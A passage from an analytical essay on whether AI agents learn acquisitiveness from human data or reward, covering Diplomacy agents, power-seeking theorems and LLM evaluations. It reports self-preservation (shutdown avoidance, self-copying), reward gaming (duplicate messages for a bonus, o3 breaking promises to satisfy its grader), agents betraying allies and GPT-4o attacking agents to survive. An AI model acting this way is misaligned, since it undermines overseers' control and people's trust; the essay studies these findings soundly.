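Meta also asked three expert players to review the tournament games. Each expert received seven games by each agent, one for each power, under anonymous labels. The experts saw different games, 21 per agent in total.

All three experts thought DORA was weak, and two complained about its aggression. One wrote that it "routinely picked fights in theaters it had no business being in". Another found that it attacked too many players at once, without considering that they would turn against it. Diplodocus-High, which had the strongest pull towards human play, impressed one expert by leaving weak allies alone even when its units stood next to centres it could easily have taken. One expert considered Diplodocus-Low exceptional but thought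 it sometimes acted too aggressively for a tournament and took gambles that a steadier player would avoid.

These comments follow the amount of human data used. The agent trained without any was the most aggressive, the one weakly pulled toward human play took too many risks, and the one strongly pulled toward it avoided attacking its allies. If this pattern is real, human records restrained expansion that reward alone would have encouraged.

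But the same reviews contain a good deal of evidence against this reading. The expert who praised Diplodocus-High for sparing allies also said that it picked fights with everyone in other games. Another called it selfish and hard to work with, and preferred Diplodocus-Low as an ally. Two experts gave Diplodocus-Low top marks for strength, while the third called it very weak. Each expert judged each agent on seven games, so a few unusual games could account for any of these opinions.

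DORA may also have gotten into fights because it misjudged people. One expert noted that DORA, playing Turkey, kept expecting Russia not to attack. That expectation might have been correct in self-play. An agent that misjudges who will retaliate will end up in too many wars, even if it seeks no more territory than other players do.

BRBot is a further problem for the idea that the penalty restrained the agents. It trained with no penalty on its own play, yet nobody singled it out as too aggressive, though it still attacked allies when it saw an opening. The experts mostly thought it tried too hard to signal friendship, sometimes to every neighbour at once, and one noticed it supporting other players in ways that invited them to take its own centres. Practising against human-like opponents may have been enough to teach it some caution.

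Expert testimony also suggests that reward made Diplodocus bolder than the people it had learned from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO. He recalls that Diplodocus often abandoned areas that people consider vital in order to push into more defensible ones that it did not yet control. As England, it once gave up its whole homeland, and with it the ability to build new units, but later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position. As Germany, usually a land power, it built fleets and attacked Scandinavia while leaving its border with France weak, and most French players never took advantage of this.

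Human play cannot explain the whole pattern, because Zijlstra says experienced players learn to avoid such openings. Dharna and colleagues suggest that reward training favours the highest average score, whereas people give more weight to the worst case. That would explain why Diplodocus expanded in ways it had not learned from human records. Zijlstra's examples are memorable games, not a sample, and do not identify the version of Diplodocus playing. Giving up home territory to take someone else's is also an odd kind of acquisitiveness, since it starts with a loss. One reviewer saw the same habit in Diplodocus-Low and judged that it usually failed.

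### Counting captures and betrayals

Measuring restraint requires counting how often an agent takes centres and turns on its allies, but the published comparisons mostly report scores, accuracy at predicting people, and opinions. A better test would be a λ sweep, in which researchers train agents that differ only in λ and compare those counts. The values could run from 0 through 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 to one so high that the agent just imitates people.

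λ affects both what an agent learns and how it picks its moves, so the researchers should vary these separately. They could first hold the λ used in play constant, as Meta did with the two Diplodocus agents, and then take a single trained agent and change only the λ it plays with. They should also train a second series from random weights. An agent trained with λ = 0 after a human start still has some human habits, while one trained with λ = 0 from a random start is essentially DORA. Each setting needs several runs, given how differently two copies of DORA turned out.

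Stronger agents reach more positions in which a capture is possible, so they will capture more often even if they are no more likely to take a given opportunity. The assigned power also affects the number of captures. In Meta's tournament, France, the best starting position, was about 100 Elo points ahead of England, the worst.

A fairer count would use the same positions for every agent. Researchers could take the human games that Meta kept out of training, find every turn on which a player had a unit next to another player's centre, and record how often each agent would order an attack on it. The human players' choices on those turns would provide a baseline. Full games against a fixed set of opponents could then show whether attacking more often improves results.

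Betrayal needs a definition that a program can apply. In the game without messages, it could mean attacking a player whose units the agent had supported, or who had supported the agent, within the past year. One of Zijlstra's games would meet this definition. Diplodocus, playing Italy, repeatedly supported Zijlstra's Austrian units in moves with no tactical purpose, apparently to signal friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left a gap in the defence, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

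*Democratizing Diplomacy* tracks promises by using one language model to find a promise in a player's messages and another to check it against the orders that follow. By this measure, four general-purpose models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. The method counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so it doesn't separate betrayal from incompetence. In a check on 50 messages, agreement between the judges was only moderate after correcting for chance. The method could also miss betrayal by an agent like CICERO, which, according to Zijlstra, tended to stop writing to a player it had decided to attack, so there would be no promise to check.

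The number of games required is manageable. Suppose one agent betrays its ally on 20% of its opportunities and another on 25%. Detecting the difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

opportunities for each agent. If a game offers five, that is about 220 games, or somewhat more because events within one game are related. Meta played 1,000 games for each of its tests among agents, so the playing would cost little next to the training.

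If the agents attack more as λ falls, their scores against human-like opponents would show whether training on human records had suppressed useful expansion or taught useful caution. If the attack rate stays about the same from λ = 0.1 down to 0, only the agents that started from random weights could show whether copying human play was necessary to reach that rate.

### Agents built on language models

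No new Diplomacy agent from 2025 or 2026 appears to have avoided human data as DORA did. Most start from language models, which are trained on human writing, and some also use human games.

*DipLLM* depends on human games indirectly, through DipNet. Its developers had DipNet play Diplomacy, used piKL with DipNet as the human-like anchor to estimate the value of each move, and trained a language model on the results. In games without messages or search, against a mix of earlier agents, it scored 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for CICERO and 5.7% for DORA. The paper calls its play more aggressive than CICERO's because it wins more often and is eliminated less often, but stronger play could equally explain both results.

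General-purpose models not trained to play Diplomacy are less inclined to expand than one might expect from the text they learned from. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a small model, Mistral-Small, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. The researchers rewrote the instructions in stages, telling the model that holding loses games and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of hold orders fell to 24.1%. With the rewritten instructions, another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine of ten games as France, up from three, and captured nearly twice as many centres.

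Human writing alone did not make these models expansionist, since people had to demand expansion. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little about Diplomacy strategy, which would mean they held their positions out of poor skill rather than restraint. A much stronger model can also stall. In an example from *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.4 stayed at five centres for 13 phases while attacking on several fronts. The paper's own agent, which also uses a language model and keeps a store of reusable skills, reached six by repeating one coordinated naval move.

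*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to a test of reward. It trained Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight language model, to play Diplomacy with messages. The reward depended mainly on supply centres, with one point for each centre gained and a bonus for holding more than at the start. Human data entered through the starting weights, but training had no KL penalty to keep the model near its original behaviour.

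In the run that Yan and colleagues analysed most closely, the model increasingly wrote as Napoleon or another emperor, used royal titles, and spoke of dividing the map into spheres of influence. It was rewarded for centres and, slightly, for sending messages, but never for sounding like an emperor. The persona must have come from human writing, and training on territory made it more common. Yan and colleagues did not test whether the persona helped the model capture territory. A side effect of the message bonus suggests that it may have spread without helping. The model learned to send duplicate messages to collect the bonus, and then began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which brought no reward.

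## Whether copied expansion carries human drives

The language model that began to write as Napoleon took the persona from people. AlphaStar and CICERO may also have copied behavior shaped by an evolved appetite for power, if that appetite is part of why human players expand. Several well-known scientists think that people seek power because of this appetite, and that intelligence alone would not make anyone seek it.

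### Power as a product of evolution

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They think we confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as primates. Intelligence helped our ancestors gain status and reproduce, as horns help other animals, but neither creates a wish to dominate. Living things have survival instincts because natural selection favoured those that had them. AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", so they did not need to develop such instincts and can serve whatever goals people set.

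Zador and LeCun draw some of their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. The two conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

In a passage that appears in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly complains that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". On this view, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as tracing despots to natural selection in one species of primate.

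A machine whose acquisitive behavior did not come from evolution, even indirectly, would count against Pinker's argument. AlphaStar and CICERO are not such machines, because they learned from people. Pinker could accept that both agents expand and reply that they copied this behavior from humans, whose ambition evolved.

But that reply also makes the argument less reassuring. Zador and LeCun expect machines to lack these drives because machines did not evolve. If training on human records can pass on the effects of human drives, we cannot rely on that reasoning for any system that learns from people, including today's language models. It would still apply to DORA, which learned Diplomacy without human games, but DORA took territory anyway.

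Machines might also acquire such drives through a selection process of their own. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection and develop instincts for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find this argument unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports a warning from the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry and two colleagues that AI able to evolve might be dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence.

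AlphaStar's league slightly resembled natural selection, since frozen copies of successful agents joined the pool of opponents. But DeepMind reset exploiters to the imitation policy, not to the successful agent. The league also selected agents for winning games, not for protecting themselves.

### The rules as a common cause

Human expansion in these games need not come from an evolved appetite for power, though people may well have one. Someone with no interest in power who simply wanted to win would still build bases and capture centres, because the rules make expansion useful for winning. The rules are therefore a common cause of expansion in people and in machines rewarded for winning.

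AlphaStar learned from people, but it may have learned what works under the rules without learning any desire to expand. Human players also have to learn what works. If they naturally expanded the right amount, Blizzard's advice column would have less reason to explain when to build another base. This is only weak evidence, since people can want to expand and still not know when to do it.

A rough calculation shows how little we can infer about drives from the fact that people expand. Suppose we start out undecided, with a 50% chance that an appetite for power contributes to human expansion. Suppose also that players would expand in 99% of long games if it does, and in 95% if they only want to win. After we see a player expand, the chance that appetite plays a part is

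0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

We have learned almost nothing. Watching an agent copy that player would not help either.

Human play would be more useful where expansion no longer helps the player, as in the last turns of a Diplomacy game under draw-size scoring, when an extra centre often adds nothing to the score. If people still take such centres, habit or appetite explains it better than the rules do. A researcher would have to allow for the possibility that aggressive players prefer games with sum-of-squares scoring.

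Developers also favour records of successful play. DeepMind fine-tuned AlphaStar on strong players' wins, and Meta had some of CICERO's models imitate the top band of players. Greedy or spiteful habits that lose games become rarer in such records but do not disappear. If a spiteful player wins 40% of their games against a calmer one, 40% of the winning records from those games still come from the spiteful player. Choosing players by rating filters out more of these habits, because a rating reflects many games.

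A policy can copy a move without copying the player's motive. An army's move into Belgium looks the same in the record whether the player was ambitious or frightened, and the policy only has to learn when people make it.

The easiest way for a network to predict ambitious players may still be to develop something that works like ambition. If a network had learned a general tendency to take whatever it could, it would probably do so even in positions where taking more does not help it win. But AlphaStar can only issue commands in StarCraft, so such a tendency could not appear outside the game.

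### What copying can preserve

Copying human games can pass on habits that an agent would not have learned from reward. The clearest example is CICERO's retaliation in games it is certain to lose, where revenge can no longer affect its score. An agent trained from scratch might pick up the same habit by chance, but reward would not reinforce it.

CICERO can also keep human habits that make it play worse. By the earlier calculation, if people in some position took revenge 60 times as often as they made peace, CICERO would take revenge too, even when peace was worth one percentage point more.

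The players in these archives are also an unusual sample of people, since they chose to spend their free time on war games. Their records may contain more rivalry than most human behaviour.

Human game records also contain restraint. Expert reviewers found DORA too aggressive and praised a more human-like agent for sparing weak allies, although their opinions were mixed. If these records made the agents more careful with allies, the agents learned caution as well as ambition from people, and anyone arguing that machines learn aggression from a violent species would have to account for both.

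### Why many goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, offer a rival explanation that does not depend on evolution. They cite LeCun, Zador and Pinker among those who suggest that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines as human. They reply with theorems about environments in which most goals make it worthwhile to keep options open.

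The environment is modeled as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. An agent's power in a state is, roughly, how much reward it could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

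For example, suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and a patient agent can choose one of n states to stay in. Its power is the expected value of the best of n draws, which is n/(n + 1). An agent stuck in a single shutdown state has a power of 1/2, one that can choose between two states has 2/3, and one that can choose among three has 3/4.

The theorems also concern how many reward functions favour each choice. For example, if an agent can stay shut down, in room A or in room B, there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to those three outcomes.

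| Shut down | Room A | Room B | Best place to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Shut down |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Shut down |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Room A |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Room A |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Room B |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Room B |

Four of the six assignments make it best to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under certain conditions, among all the ways of rearranging a reward function's values among the states, at least as many favour the choice that leaves more options as favour the one that leaves fewer.

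Extra bases and units usually give a player more options, so the result makes it less surprising that players with many different goals would want them. However, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, but StarCraft hides much of the map from each player.

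The theorems also concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal. An example in their appendix shows why this matters. An agent can go left, where it can easily reach two final states, or right, where there are three, but it can reach two of those three only by choosing one exact action out of an astronomically large number.

With random rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has a power of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that has learned by trying actions at random will not have found the two rare options on the right. This leaves it with one option there and two on the left, so its power is 1/2 on the right and 2/3 on the left. A StarCraft agent learning from scratch faces a similar problem, because a new base is valuable only to an agent that has learned how to use it.

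Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the approach to other kinds of decision-making, including random choice and choices based on learning. This deals with part of the problem, but we still cannot predict what a particular trained network will do from a tendency across many possible agents.

Thorstad's reason is that an agent whose rewards match the first row of the table will shut itself down, regardless of the four rows that favour a room. They would matter only if training could easily have given the agent one of those sets of rewards instead. Thorstad doubts that it could, at least for intelligent agents that learn their values in reasonably well-chosen environments. A person who would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her does not lack the opposite values merely by luck, and adding blackmail and murder to the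 possible actions does not make that person more likely to commit a crime.

The count also depends on how we describe the options. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has three states and the two rooms remain, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 60% of the possible assignments, so most reward functions favour going there.

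AlphaStar's reward function is known, so we do not need to count alternative reward functions. Bases help it win under the rules. We cannot determine from the theorems whether AlphaStar builds bases because it learned to from reward or because it copied people who already knew that bases help.

### Imitation and reward in language models

Researchers can also separate the effects of copying and reward in language models by asking one model the same questions at several stages of training. A language model first learns to predict human writing, which is a form of imitation. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers, and many also train it on preferences between answers or on rewards.

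Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on the same 76 scenarios. The scenarios cover behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the behaviour. The final stage of training was reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics or coding.

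| Stage of training | Answers showing the behaviour | Share of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came during preference training, before reinforcement learning began. Between the first and last rows, 13 scenarios stopped producing the behaviour and three started. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. There, 17 scenarios stopped producing the behaviour and seven started, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The early rise is less certain than the fall, because a second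 judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at step 200, against 88% at the end.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct answers gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or preserve itself. Their results are therefore consistent with the view that reward encourages acquisitiveness when gathering resources raises the reward, as it does in StarCraft, but need not do so otherwise.

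Other reinforcement learning has had different effects. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which more training on human feedback made models express a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. People judge the answers in such training, so human influence can enter through the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that during reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to do what it believed its grader rewarded, even if that meant breaking a promise.

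Imitation alone can produce the behaviour. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) tested three versions of Qwen3 in two sizes on the same 76 scenarios. One short addition to the prompt encouraged the model to protect its ability to act, and another told it to be open and accept human control. The table gives the share of usable answers that showed the behaviour.

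| Version of Qwen3 | Encouraged, small model | Encouraged, large model | Discouraged, small model | Discouraged, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | 65.9% | 60.0% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| Also trained to follow instructions | 71.8% | 81.7% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Also trained for long reasoning | 81.7% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

Further training mostly made the models more responsive to the prompt, whether it encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Reasoning training had no consistent effect when the prompt encouraged the behaviour. Hoscilowicz also warns against inferring drives or intentions from such answers, because several incompatible accounts of a model's inner workings can fit the same output.

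The confound in AlphaStar also affects these comparisons. Each model had learned from human writing before reinforcement learning, so a rise or fall in a behaviour during that stage shows how reward changed it but can't show whether reward could have created it. DORA made a comparison without human data possible in Diplomacy, but a language model that had never seen human writing could not read the questions.

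Researchers can still change what a model copies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model then answered questions with two options, one of which served goals such as self-preservation or gaining resources. On questions related to the added documents, the model with ordinary training text chose the self-serving option 45% of the time. Removing most writing about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding documents about AI systems that behaved well lowered it to 9%, and adding documents about ones that behaved badly raised it to 51%.

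A model guessing at random would choose the self-serving option half the time, so 45% and 51% are not strong evidence of an appetite for power. The fall to 9% is much better evidence that copying matters, and it lasted through later training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, that model still chose the self-serving option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

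These results do not fit well with the idea that models inherit a general human drive. The model trained on little text about AI was still trained on a great deal of text about people and their ambitions, yet it chose the self-serving option less often than the model trained on text about both. The models seem to have learned this behavior at least partly from descriptions of how AI behaves.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, attribute similar behaviour to human writing in general. They put language models in a simulated world where agents lose energy over time and die when it runs out. The instructions did not tell the agents to survive, but said they could share energy or kill others to take theirs. In one test, two agents started with little energy and could not find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku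 never attacked and shared its energy in 83%.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed reasoning about survival, which is common in human writing. But both models had learned from human writing, so that cannot by itself explain why one attacked and the other shared. Judging by the percentages, each model also appears to have had only six trials. Adding one sentence to the instructions, telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, reduced its attack rate from 83% to 17%.
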